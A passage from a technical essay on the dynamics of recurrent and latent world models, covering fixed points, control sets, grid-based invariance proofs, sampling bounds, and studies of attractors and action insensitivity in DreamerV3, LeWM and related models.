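This reduces infinitely many sequences to two frozen maps, one with a held at −0.5 and one with a held at 0.5. At a = −0.5, the neuron has a stable fixed point at 0.802 and an unstable one at 0.585. Any state above 0.585 stays above it under every admissible sequence, and the high response always lies between 0.802 and 0.986, the stable fixed point for a = 0.5. Each step that starts and ends between −0.585 and 0.585 multiplies small distances by at least 1.3, so for a given sequence only one starting state can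 remain in that range forever. All other starting states end up high or low, so the echo index is exactly 2 for every admissible sequence.

The shortcut fails if a larger state can lead to a smaller next state. For example, the linear model

x_{t+1} = −0.9x_t + a_t

with a between −0.1 and 0.1 never moves more than 0.1 from zero if it starts there and a is held at either extreme. But if the agent alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the state goes through 0.1, −0.19 and 0.271, and its swings grow towards 1. The worst sequence takes the state ten times as far as the worst held input.

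The actions must also have an order. The matrices A and B from the previous section, which made the state grow when they alternated, have no negative entries, so each preserves the order of states. But A gives a larger first component and B a larger second one, so neither is the extreme action. A trained GRU has weights of both signs and many action channels, and testing its extreme held actions proves nothing about the other actions.

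### Latching a bit against bounded inputs

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied the same neuron with an adjustable self-connection w, and called long-term storage of a bit "information latching". If w is greater than 1, the neuron keeps its sign as long as every input is smaller in size than a threshold h*. An input that stays above h* for enough steps flips it. For w = 2, h* is the fold at 0.533. For a proof, they cite *Unified integration of explicit knowledge and learning by example in recurrent networks* (1995), which builds the rules of a finite-state machine into a network's connections.

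Their Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to larger networks of the form y_{t+1} = F(y_t) + u_t, where u_t is the input. If the Jacobian's norm stays below λ < 1 within a distance d of the trajectory that the network would take with no input, then inputs no larger than (1 − λ)d keep the state within d of that trajectory. For the neuron with w = 2, the best choice of d guarantees safety only for inputs up to about 0.30. This misses almost half of the true range because the theorem applies the steepest slope in the neighbourhood to all of it.

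Bengio and colleagues also found that if the state stays where the map contracts, the effect of an early state on a later one shrinks exponentially, and so does the gradient that training relies on. With a contraction factor of 0.84 per step, at most 0.073 of the effect remains after 15 steps and at most 3 × 10^−8 after 100. This makes it hard to learn by gradient descent what to store in the regions that are easiest to certify.

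In their experiments, training often failed to find the right inputs for the latch as sequences became longer. Noise may have contributed to this, along with the gradient. One experiment started with w = 1.25, where h* is only 0.078, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 (variance 0.2). Unless training increased w, noise that large would often have erased the bit.

Theorem 4.3 of Ceni and colleagues gives a similar guarantee around any held input a₀. If the frozen map for a₀ brings every state near a fixed point closer to it by at least a factor M < 1, then for some distance r, every input sequence that stays within r of a₀ has exactly one stable response near that point. By reasoning much like that behind the tracking bound, if the change of input shifts the next state by at most γ, the response stays within γ/(1 − M) of the fixed point. If there are n such fixed points, there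 are at least n stable responses.

The theorem doesn't give a value for r, so it has to be worked out for each model. In the one-neuron model, the interval from 0.75 to 1 remains invariant for inputs up to 0.527 in size, which is very close to the fold. The assumption about M also requires the largest singular value at the fixed point to be below 1, which is stricter than requiring every eigenvalue to have absolute value below 1. Ceni and colleagues expect the result to hold for every stable fixed point that meets the weaker eigenvalue condition. It does, because one can always choose a norm in which the map contracts near such a point.

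Two joystick actions may be too far apart for Theorem 4.3 to cover both. Theorem 4.1 does not require the inputs to be close together, but applying it requires finding the region Q.

### Control sets

Control theory offers a way to find such regions by determining where an agent could steer the state. *Global controllability properties of linear control systems* (2025) describes control sets as sets of complete approximate controllability. From any state in a control set, some admissible sequence leads as close as desired to any other state in it, and no larger set containing it has this property. A control set is invariant if no admissible sequence can take the state out of it.

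These sets replace attractors when any action may come next. Colonius and Kliemann state in *On the Global Controllability Structure of Nonlinear Systems* that generically all trajectories enter invariant control sets over time. "Generically" allows exceptions, and a policy that depends on the state could produce one. In the one-neuron model, the policy a = −2x holds the state at zero whenever |x| is at most 0.25, although zero lies in neither invariant set.

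When the input range is small, the one-neuron model has three control sets, which grow as the range widens. The low set is the mirror image of the high set.

| Largest input size | High control set | Middle control set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.958 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.908 to 0.978 | −0.311 to 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 to 0.986 | −0.585 to 0.585 |
| 0.533 | 0.707 to 0.987 | −0.707 to 0.707 |
| 0.6 | merged: −0.989 to 0.989 | merged |

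The high and low sets are invariant until the merger. The agent can leave the middle set in either direction but can't return. Once the range passes 0.533, the agent can steer from any part of the merged set to any other, so the neuron no longer holds a bit that every action sequence preserves.

A chain control set is defined in the same way, except that the state may jump between pieces of trajectory, and the definition must hold however small the allowed jumps are. The difference matters when the range is exactly 0.533, the value at which the sets merge. The high and middle sets then touch at 0.707. Holding a = −0.533 brings a high state ever closer to that point but never past it, so there are still three control sets. An arbitrarily small jump would carry the state across, so there is only one chain control set. A safety analysis should use chain control sets because rounding and small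 modelling errors act like jumps.

Colonius and Kliemann show that every control set with an interior lies inside a chain control set. *On the structure of uniformly hyperbolic chain control sets* (2015) examines how both types of set change as the input range grows. In the case it studies, each chain control set shrinks to a single equilibrium as the range goes to zero, and the sets must merge at some larger range. For a class of equations with additive control, *Bifurcations of the Controlled Escape Equation* shows that control sets change continuously at all but countably many values of the input range.

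*Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems* (2011) proves, under mild assumptions, that minimal invariant sets, which contain no smaller invariant sets, always bifurcate suddenly. Either an existing set jumps in size or a new one appears. In the neuron, the minimal invariant sets are the high and low control sets. Each is about 0.28 long just before they merge, and the single set just after the merger is 1.97 long. A small increase in an actuator's range could therefore completely invalidate a proof.

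*Bifurcations of the Hénon map with additive bounded noise* (2025) shows that a minimal invariant set can change suddenly only if it collides with its dual repeller, a companion set that marks the limit of its attraction. In the neuron, the edge of the high set falls from 0.958 to 0.707 as the range grows, while the edge of the middle set rises from 0 to meet it, so an analyst can get some warning of such a change by tracking the gap between them. The paper also notes that many standard tools, including the implicit function theorem, are not readily available for this kind of problem, so the continuation methods used for a single held action do not carry over directly.

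Most of this theory concerns continuous time, but *Control sets, the control flow and relations to random systems* (Colonius, 2018) also sets it up for discrete-time update rules like a world model's. The theory can also cover randomness by treating each random draw as another input. This is very demanding for an RSSM. In DreamerV3, z consists of 32 variables with 32 classes each, and every class has a positive probability, so a proof covering every possible draw must allow about 10^48 values of z at each step.

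### Computing the regions with a grid

A computer can look for these regions by replacing the state space with a finite number of cells:

1. Choose a box that the state can't leave, such as the cube from −1 to 1 for a tanh network, and divide it into cells.
2. For each cell, compute a region that is certain to contain every next state, for all states in the cell and all admissible actions. This region may be too large but must never be too small.
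3. Draw an edge from the cell to every cell that this region touches.
4. Find the strongly connected parts of the graph, which are groups of cells where a path leads from each cell to every other.
5. Record which parts can reach which. The result is called a Morse graph, and a part with no edges leading out of it is an invariant region.

For the one-neuron model with inputs up to 0.5 in size, eight cells of width 0.25 are enough. The cell from 0.75 to 1 maps into the range from 0.762 to 0.987, so its only edge leads back to itself. The cell from 0.5 to 0.75 maps into the range from 0.462 to 0.964, so it has edges to three cells, including the top one. The full graph has three strongly connected parts: the top cell, the bottom cell and the six cells between them. Edges lead from the middle part to both end cells but none lead back, which proves again that the bit survives.

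A missing edge proves that no admissible action can take a state in one cell to the other in one step. If the graph has no path from one region to another, no admissible sequence of any length leads there. An edge proves much less, because the computed region may be larger than the true one, or only a few states in the cell may make the step. For instance, with four cells of width 0.5, the cell from 0.5 to 1 has an edge to the cell below, so the graph contains a path from 0.9 to the low state, although no input sequence in this range can take the neuron there. Smaller cells remove such false paths.

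The same method can handle limits on how long an action is held if each node records a counter as well as a cell. Ashwin and Ceni draw such a counter for two actions, where the agent must hold action 0 for at least three steps and action 1 for between four and six. The counter needs nine nodes, three for action 0 and six for action 1, whereas a direct description based on the last seven actions would need up to 128. Combining the counter with the grid gives nine nodes per cell, with edges only where the limits allow them.

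Limiting the action sequence can preserve a memory that unrestricted actions would destroy. Suppose the neuron can receive a = 0 or a = 1, but at least two steps of a = 0 must follow each step of a = 1. If x starts at or below −0.94, it is at most −0.706 after a = 1. The two steps of a = 0 bring it to at most −0.888 and then −0.944, which is back in the starting region, and further steps of a = 0 keep it there. The low state survives every sequence that respects the limit, even though a = 1 is far beyond the fold. The proof needs a different interval for each value of the counter. A limit on how fast the action may change works similarly, with the previous action added to the state.

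The method requires too many cells for large models, such as a DreamerV3 model with 8,192 recurrent units. With 10 cells per axis, six dimensions require a million cells, nine require a billion, and two hundred would require 10^200. Even with two cells per axis, two hundred dimensions would require about 10^60. Subdividing only the cells that lie on cycles saves work, but only if those cells fill a small part of the space.

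### Larger networks

Some large networks have a structure that lets us find invariant regions without a grid. *Local Feedback Multilayered Networks* (Frasconi, Gori and Soda, 1992) studies networks in which each neuron feeds back only to itself, so each memory can be analysed alone. The one-neuron proof still holds if the neurons are weakly connected, because signals from the others count as part of the input. Suppose every neuron has a self-connection of 2, and the absolute weights from all other neurons, plus the largest effect of any action, add up to at most 0.5. Then every neuron that starts with |x| at or above 0.75 keeps its sign under every action sequence. For 200 neurons, adding up 200 rows of weights is enough to prove that 2^200 invariant boxes exist.

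However, a network would pass this test only if the average weight between its neurons were below 0.0026. Trained networks often spread a memory over many strongly connected neurons, as in the rings and surfaces of slow points described earlier, and these networks would fail.

Reachability analysis is more general. It starts from a set of states and computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the model could reach. If the set at some step fits inside the starting set, every later state lies in one of the sets already computed. But exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, and replacing them with simple shapes adds error at each step.

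The errors can become much larger than the true set even in two dimensions. For example, a map might rotate the state by 45 degrees and shrink it by 10 per cent at each step. After 15 steps, the true set is 21 per cent of its original width. But if the analyst replaces the set with an upright square at each step, that square has to be √2 times wider to contain the rotated one. Its width therefore grows by 27 per cent per step and reaches 37 times the original after 15 steps. More flexible shapes reduce this error but require more computation.

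Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, wrote that computing the reachable outputs of recurrent networks was an open problem, although methods existed for networks without recurrence. They noted that input-to-state stability gives an explicit bound, but one that may be far too loose. Even for their own small example, with five LSTM cells and so ten state variables, they used sampling instead.

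Looser regions are much easier to compute. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, give a sequence of nested invariant boxes for LSTMs and prove that no bounded input sequence can take the state out of any of them. The calculation starts from the fact that every unit's output h lies between −1 and 1. This limits how far the gates can open, which limits the cell state, which gives a tighter limit on h. Repeating the calculation with the new limit gives a smaller box.

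For example, take a one-unit LSTM whose gates and candidate all have weight 0.5 on an action between −1 and 1, weight 1 on h and no bias. Repeating the calculation lowers the limit on the size of its cell state from 4.06 to 3.23 and then 3.11, and the limit settles near 3.08. The calculation uses only sums of weights, so it takes little compute even for thousands of units. Smaller boxes also make it easier to prove δISS. But every box is centred on zero and would contain both a high memory and a low one, so the method can show that the state stays bounded but not that the model remembers anything.

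Another option is to compress the state to two or three numbers and build the grid there. Suppose an encoder E turns the full state x into a short vector y, and a small model g predicts how y changes. The graph for g gives valid proofs about the full model only if

‖E(f(x, a)) − g(E(x), a)‖ ≤ e

for every state x in the region and every admissible action a. The analyst can then enlarge each computed region by e before drawing the edges. If e is only the largest error seen in some test rollouts, a missing edge proves nothing about states and actions outside those rollouts.

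The regions must also allow for the error e. Suppose the one-neuron model is itself such a compressed model. With inputs of magnitude up to 0.5, some high region remains invariant only if e is at most 0.016. With inputs up to 0.3, e can be as large as 0.116. If the error were 0.05 per step, we could therefore use the compressed model to prove that the bit survives the smaller range of actions, but we couldn't prove it for the larger range.

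### What sampling can guarantee

When invariance can't be proved, the analyst can run random action sequences and count how many take the state out of the region. Suppose none of 3,000 independent sequences do. If the true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation works for any kind of model, with any number of neurons.

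Bonassi and colleagues used this approach to bound the output of a five-cell LSTM they had trained to predict the acidity in a simulated chemical reactor. They drew random starting states and input sequences, ran the network for 2,000 steps each time, and recorded the largest output. They wanted a new random sequence to have at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that value, and to be wrong about this only once in a million tests. Their formula required 2,964 sequences, though 1,375 would have been enough, since 0.99^1375 is below one in a million. The network's outputs covered almost the same range as the simulated reactor's.

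This guarantee covers only sequences drawn the same way. The sampled inputs stayed constant for 30 to 200 steps at a time, so the result does not apply to a controller that changes its input at every step. Bonassi and colleagues require the sampled inputs to match how the system will be operated. This is hard to do for a world model, because the policy or planner that uses the model keeps changing during training.

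In the one-neuron model, tests with random actions can be badly misleading. Suppose one of 18 actions gives an input of 0.6 and the other 17 give 0. From the low state at −0.958, holding the first action for 12 steps flips the bit. Fewer than 12 uses can't flip it in any order, because each step with zero input lowers the state or leaves it unchanged. The probability that a random 50-step sequence uses the action at least 12 times is about 1.4 × 10^−5. A test with 3,000 random sequences would therefore miss the flip at least 95 per cent of the time, although an agent that holds the action would trigger it every time.

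Testing each held action as well would catch this failure in 18 runs, but it would miss failures that occur only when the agent alternates between actions. A search that adjusts the sequence to push the state towards the edge of its region can find both kinds. Any failure it finds proves that the region is not invariant under the model. If it finds none, the search still doesn't provide a failure rate, because the sequences it tried are not independent random draws.

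## What has been measured in trained world models

Researchers have mostly measured where a trained world model's rollouts go under a policy or a given action sequence. They could also compute a trained RSSM's fixed points by running the standard search with one action held constant at a time. Three searches of recent preprints found no study that does this for any trained world model, or that follows the fixed points from one action to another. The searches did not cover work on Lyapunov exponents or action-driven predictive networks, so such a study may exist under another name.

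The closest work is *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), which trains an encoder to turn a short sequence of images into a small latent vector, and a network to predict later vectors. It then divides the latent space into cells and builds a Morse graph to find the attractors and the region that leads to each. The paper tests the method on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link acrobot and a humanoid. *MORALS* (2023) had already applied the idea to a simulated two-legged robot, using the robot's full state instead of images, and found two attractors.

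In both studies, a single controller drives the robot, and the latent network has no action input. The attractors are therefore properties of the robot and controller together, and the graph can't be used to predict what other actions would do.

Aladin and colleagues overstate their result when they call their regions a formal guarantee of the long-term outcome. They assign a cell to an attractor if the graph has any path from the cell to that attractor, but the cell may also have a path to a different one. A guarantee would require every path from the cell to lead to the same attractor. They also build the graph only from cells near the training data, so the result does not apply to a trajectory that leaves those cells.

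*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* analyses a trained Dreamer agent by extracting small subnetworks that are sufficient for its goal-directed behaviour. This differs from finding where the state settles.

### Imagined rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of attractors in trained RSSMs. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg, and running on two legs. They ran training five times per task, for a million environment steps each time. They tested a categorical RSSM and a Gaussian one with 30 stochastic variables and 200 recurrent units.

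They also trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state. Where their predictions disagree, the model has probably seen little data, so researchers often treat disagreement as a warning that the model's predictions are unreliable.

For each training run, Berger and colleagues produced 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. They did this in three ways: with fresh observations at every step, without observations while the policy chose each action (closed loop), and without observations while replaying recorded actions (open loop). From the states visited, they picked the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.

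Researchers tracked the rollouts by projecting the latent states onto the two directions of greatest variation and drawing arrows for the average one-step movement in each part of the plane. Closed-loop rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards the main stream of arrows, which lay in regions well supported by training data. A comparison model that predicted the body's physical state without a latent space became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state.

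A decoder turned each latent state into body positions, and a simulator carried out the same actions from the same start. The gap between predicted and simulated positions grew during closed-loop rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. An agent that relies on disagreement to detect errors would therefore get no warning late in a rollout, when the error is largest.

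Averaged over 5,000 rollouts, the reward predicted in closed loop was also higher than the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. These predictions were accurate when fresh observations were supplied. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions overlap with high-scoring behaviour because a trained agent spends most of its time doing well.

Disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat even without an attractor. Each set of ten unfamiliar states came from about 100,000 visited states, and extreme values of a noisy quantity tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But this does not explain why the error grows while disagreement stays low, which also happened in runs that started from familiar states.

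The arrows are weaker evidence about fixed points. In the Gaussian model, each arrow averages over states that may differ in the 228 dimensions the plane leaves out, and over whatever actions the policy chose in those states. A state can look settled in the plane while it moves in the other dimensions. For the cheetah, the familiar region is presumably a running gait, so the rollout may approach a cycle that passes through many actions, even if no single frozen map has an attractor there. Berger and colleagues call the attractor behaviour an observation, not a definitive finding, and leave a formal account to future work.

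States can be attracted to a region and still move apart within it. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) measured how errors spread in LeWM, a model that predicts latent states from a short window of earlier ones. The errors grew by a factor of 8.74 over 20 steps, or about 11 per cent per step. LeWM is not an RSSM, but Bhand and Joshi found similar expansion in small GRU-based models with actions.

The open-loop rollouts are weak evidence that the policy contributes to the attraction. Berger and colleagues used them as a source of unfamiliar states because replayed actions tended to become mismatched with the latent state. If the latent dynamics alone pulled every rollout back to familiar states, the rollouts with replayed actions should have returned there too. The evidence is weak because an unusual action can cause high disagreement even in a familiar state.

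A pull towards familiar states could also hide real changes in the environment. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) tested a DreamerV3 model of a walking robot after altering a physical parameter, μ. As μ fell from 0.5 to 0.10, the trained policy's reward dropped from about 650 to 200, but the model's imagined rollouts did not reflect the change. Each rollout started from five observations of the altered environment, which may have been too few for the model to infer the new physics.

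### What a policy adds to the Jacobian

A policy can create attractors that don't exist when holding any single action constant. A fixed point x* under a deterministic policy π is also a fixed point of the map with the action held at a* = π(x*), but its stability can differ between the two cases.

The difference appears when the state moves slightly away from x*. If d is a small displacement, the policy changes its action by about (∂π/∂x)d. The next displacement therefore includes the direct effect of d and the effect of the changed action:

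(∂f/∂x)d + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂x)d

The closed-loop Jacobian is thus

J_π = J + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂x)

where J is the Jacobian of the frozen map for a*, and all derivatives are taken at x* and a*.

In the one-neuron model x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a_t), the closed-loop eigenvalue at a fixed point is (1 − x²)(2 + k), where k is the slope of the policy at that point. Suppose the policy chooses a = 0 at the fixed point. The point x = 0 is unstable when the action is held at 0, but any k between −3 and −1 makes it stable. At x = 0.958, the neuron is nearly saturated and the eigenvalue is 0.083(2 + k), so k would have to be above about 10 or below about −14 to make the point unstable.

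In larger models, the rank of the extra term is at most the number of action channels. Even a policy with one channel, whose extra term has rank at most one, can change all the eigenvalues. By a standard result in control theory, if one channel can steer a linear model to any state, some linear feedback through that channel gives the model any chosen set of eigenvalues (with complex ones in conjugate pairs).

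Discrete actions are simpler because a policy that always takes its highest-rated action changes action only when the state crosses a boundary where another action becomes the highest-rated. Away from these boundaries, ∂π/∂x is zero, so the closed-loop and held-action Jacobians are equal. A stable closed-loop fixed point in an Atari model is therefore also stable under its held action, unless it lies on a boundary. An analyst could look for such points by searching each of the 18 frozen maps for fixed points and checking whether the policy takes that map's action there.

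The tasks Berger and colleagues used have continuous actions, so this shortcut does not apply. Even if one of their closed-loop rollouts settled at a point, the state might leave that point once the action was held constant and the policy no longer corrected small displacements.

### Stuck under random actions

Rollouts can also get stuck without a policy. In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained video models on two mazes and a Minecraft map. The layouts were fixed, so each action sequence had one correct outcome. An autoencoder compressed the frames, and a diffusion model predicted the next latent states.

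Xia and colleagues generated 10,000 frames under random actions in the larger maze. The model could show a wall of a single colour for thousands of consecutive frames. It also jumped between distant places that looked alike. The researchers call the places where it gets stuck "attractor states" and the jumps "teleportation".

They attribute the errors to the autoencoder. It learns to reproduce pixels, so it places similar views close together in the latent space, even views from opposite ends of the maze. When they sorted the latent states into 20 clusters, a single cluster often covered scattered parts of the map. A model with the same architecture that received the true position and heading made almost no errors.

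They then added two terms to the autoencoder's training loss. One pulls together the latent states from a short stretch of a trajectory, and the other pushes apart those from different trajectories. In the larger maze, these terms reduced the error from 0.106 to 0.058 when reading the agent's position and heading from the latent state. The new model continued to explore the maze during the 10,000-frame rollout.

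This is good evidence that the latent representation causes much of the failure. It is weaker evidence about attractors, because Xia and colleagues computed no fixed points and present the longest rollouts as examples, without statistics. Since the actions were random, the state must have stayed near the wall under many actions, which resembles an invariant region more than a fixed point under one constant action. But the region is not strictly invariant if the model can leave it by teleporting. The rollouts also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the model had largely stopped responding to its actions.

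### Models that barely respond to actions

The matrix ∂f/∂a measures how strongly the next state depends on the action. It appears in the closed-loop Jacobian and in the formula for how fast a fixed point moves. *ATM* (2026) points out that planning in a latent space also depends on this matrix. The paper tests whether changes in the latent state retain information about the action, but does not estimate the matrix itself.

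If ∂f/∂a is close to zero everywhere, all the frozen maps are nearly identical. Their fixed points barely move between actions, and a region that traps the state under one action will probably trap it under all of them. An analyst could then prove that no action sequence takes the model into a dangerous region, even though many would in the real environment.

Gan, Zeng and colleagues (*ActSWM*, 2026) found this kind of failure in LeWM and call it "context collapse". They gave the model 32 steps of Minecraft play and had it predict the next 32 steps twice, once with the player's recorded actions and once with every action set to zero. They compared each prediction with the encoded real future using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the results at the end of the rollout.

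| Model | Recorded actions | Zero actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| LeWM with multi-step training | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| LeWM with multi-step training and a trained action readout | 0.698 | 0.106 | 0.592 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

Multi-step training made LeWM's predictions much more accurate but hardly more sensitive to actions. The model could evidently predict most of what happened next from the earlier frames. It would have scored excellently on a test that used only recorded actions, so such a test would not have revealed its low sensitivity to actions.

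Gan and colleagues' model, ActSWM, adds two training terms. One penalises the model when its predictions with the recorded action and with a zero action have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The other trains the latent states so that a fixed, randomly initialised network can recover the action from each transition.

The gap of 0.760 therefore partly measures what the model was trained to do. The paper also has no recordings of what would have happened under zero actions, so a model that exaggerated the effect of doing nothing could score just as well. A large gap for this one comparison also does not show that the model can tell left from right.

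The planning results are more convincing. With the same planner, ActSWM mined a stone block in 19 of 20 trials and LeWM in 10. ActSWM built a pillar in 17 trials and LeWM in 11, and ActSWM placed a torch in 20 and LeWM in 19. Only the stone-mining difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The zero-action rollout holds the action at zero for 32 steps, so it comes closest of these experiments to testing a frozen map. The state in these models would be the whole window of past frames and actions, and Gan and colleagues do not report whether it settles.

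### Preserving a distribution on average

A model can respond to actions and still end up in states that never occur in its environment. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, study the distribution of states that a model generates after very many steps. They want this distribution to match the one in the training data.

Suppose the data come from a behaviour policy that has run until the distribution of states stopped changing. One environment step, averaged over that policy's actions, then leaves that distribution unchanged. Du and Chen build the same property into their model. Its latent states have a standard Gaussian distribution, and each step mixes the state with an encoded action and fresh noise in proportions that keep the distribution Gaussian, whatever weights the model learns.

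A world model can preserve the distribution of states on average over actions without preserving it under any single action. In a simple example, the state and the action are each 0 or 1, and the next state equals the action. If the agent picks actions by tossing a fair coin, the state is always equally likely to be 0 or 1. But holding the action at 0 sends every state to 0, and holding it at 1 sends every state to 1, so the map for each fixed action has a fixed point that attracts every state.

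If each held action had to preserve the Gaussian distribution, a deterministic model could not have any stable fixed points, so it could not represent a game character that stops at a wall. A deterministic frozen map with a stable fixed point sends some small ball around that point into a smaller ball inside it. If the map preserved the distribution, the smaller ball would need at least as much probability as the larger one, which is impossible because the shell between them has positive probability.

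Even under the stricter rule, a policy can create an attractor. Du and Chen give a second example in which action 0 leaves the state unchanged and action 1 flips it. Both held actions preserve the coin-toss distribution. But if the policy sets the action equal to the state, a state of 0 stays at 0 and a state of 1 flips to 0. As in the closed-loop calculation above, the policy creates an attractor that neither held action has.

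Six kinds of model, trained from images on 12 control tasks with three runs for each combination of model and task, ran for 100,000 steps. A rollout counted as surviving if its values stayed finite and no latent variable exceeded a million in magnitude.

| Model | Rollouts surviving 100,000 steps | Error at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the average distribution | 100% | 0.127 |
| Same, without mixing the action into the state | 99.99% | 0.142 |
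| Ordinary Gaussian transition | 51% | 0.071 |
| Conditional RealNVP (an invertible network) | 24% | 0.112 |
| Trained on multi-step predictions | 34% | 0.169 |
| Penalised for departing from the data's distribution | 44% | 0.112 |

The ordinary Gaussian model was the most accurate over ten steps, but almost half its rollouts did not survive, so short-term accuracy is a poor guide to long-term stability. Survival alone is a weak test, because a rollout stuck in the wrong place also survives. The distribution-preserving model also passed a stricter test, in which its distance from the data's distribution after 100,000 steps matched the value predicted from its Gaussian reference to within 0.0002 on average.

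This agreement is less surprising because the default model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of replacing its whole state with a fresh Gaussian draw. Over 100,000 steps, this happens about 100 times on average. A version without these resets did equally well in 12 runs, so they aren't the only reason for the result. Each reset also erases everything the model remembers, which would be a serious problem in the middle of a task.

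Du and Chen also trained DreamerV3, which uses an RSSM, on four of the tasks. Its ten-step error was 0.0024, compared with 0.1206 for their model, and all its rollouts survived for 1,000 steps. They did not measure it at 100,000 steps, so the comparison leaves open how an RSSM behaves over rollouts that long.

Their guarantee is strongest for the policy that collected the data. For other policies, they bound the drift by a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. When the policy that collected the data is continuous and random, this measure is infinite for any policy that picks a single definite action. The bound therefore gives no information about a held action or a planner that always carries out its best sequence. In 172 of 348 planning tests, the planner failed because too few of the imagined futures stayed finite.

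### High reward without faithful dynamics

An agent's success might seem to show that its world model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three simple control tasks, with a definition of accuracy that covers every state and action. Let the environment follow the rule s_{t+1} = w(s_t, a_t), and let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder assigns to the true state s. The model is faithful if

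f(r(s), a) = r(w(s, a))

for every state s and action a, and if r never gives two different true states the same latent state.

Under this definition, action a leaves the environment at s exactly when r(s) is a fixed point of the model's frozen map. If w(s, a) = s, the equation gives f(r(s), a) = r(s). Conversely, if r(s) is a fixed point, then r(w(s, a)) = r(s), and since r maps different states to different latent states, w(s, a) = s. The model could still have extra fixed points at latent states that don't correspond to any environment state.

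Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured faithfulness by giving each model a recorded action sequence and comparing its predicted latent states with those the encoder computed from the real observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the percentage of variation in the encoded states that the predictions explain. They tested DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2, an agent that learns its latent model from rewards without reconstructing images.

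On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, one version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, almost the same as the 878 it earned with the full physical state. But its consistency fell from 79.5 per cent after 10 steps to 5.0 per cent after 30. With the same inputs, LeWM's consistency was 94.4 per cent after 30 steps, but its reward was only 195, against 757 with the full state.

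Part of the difficulty is estimating speed from images. Across models and tasks, when a separate network predicted positions from the latent state, its errors were usually 0 to 7 per cent of those for a shuffled control. For velocities, they were 3 to 22 per cent of the control's. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved the ten-step consistency of TD-MPC2, but that of DreamerV3 fell from 63.8 to 37.9 per cent.

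Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show that a model with exact dynamics can still have low consistency if its encoder is noisy. A small error in the first latent state grows during the rollout, so consistency collapses while reward can stay high. They describe their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all latent world models fail this way.

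DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were also tested on trajectories from a random policy. If the agents learned mainly from their own behaviour, as such agents usually do, many of these states and actions would have been unfamiliar, so the scores may understate how accurate the models are on the agents' usual behaviour. Random trajectories are still the more relevant test of a claim about every admissible action sequence, because a trained policy tries only a few of the actions available in each state.
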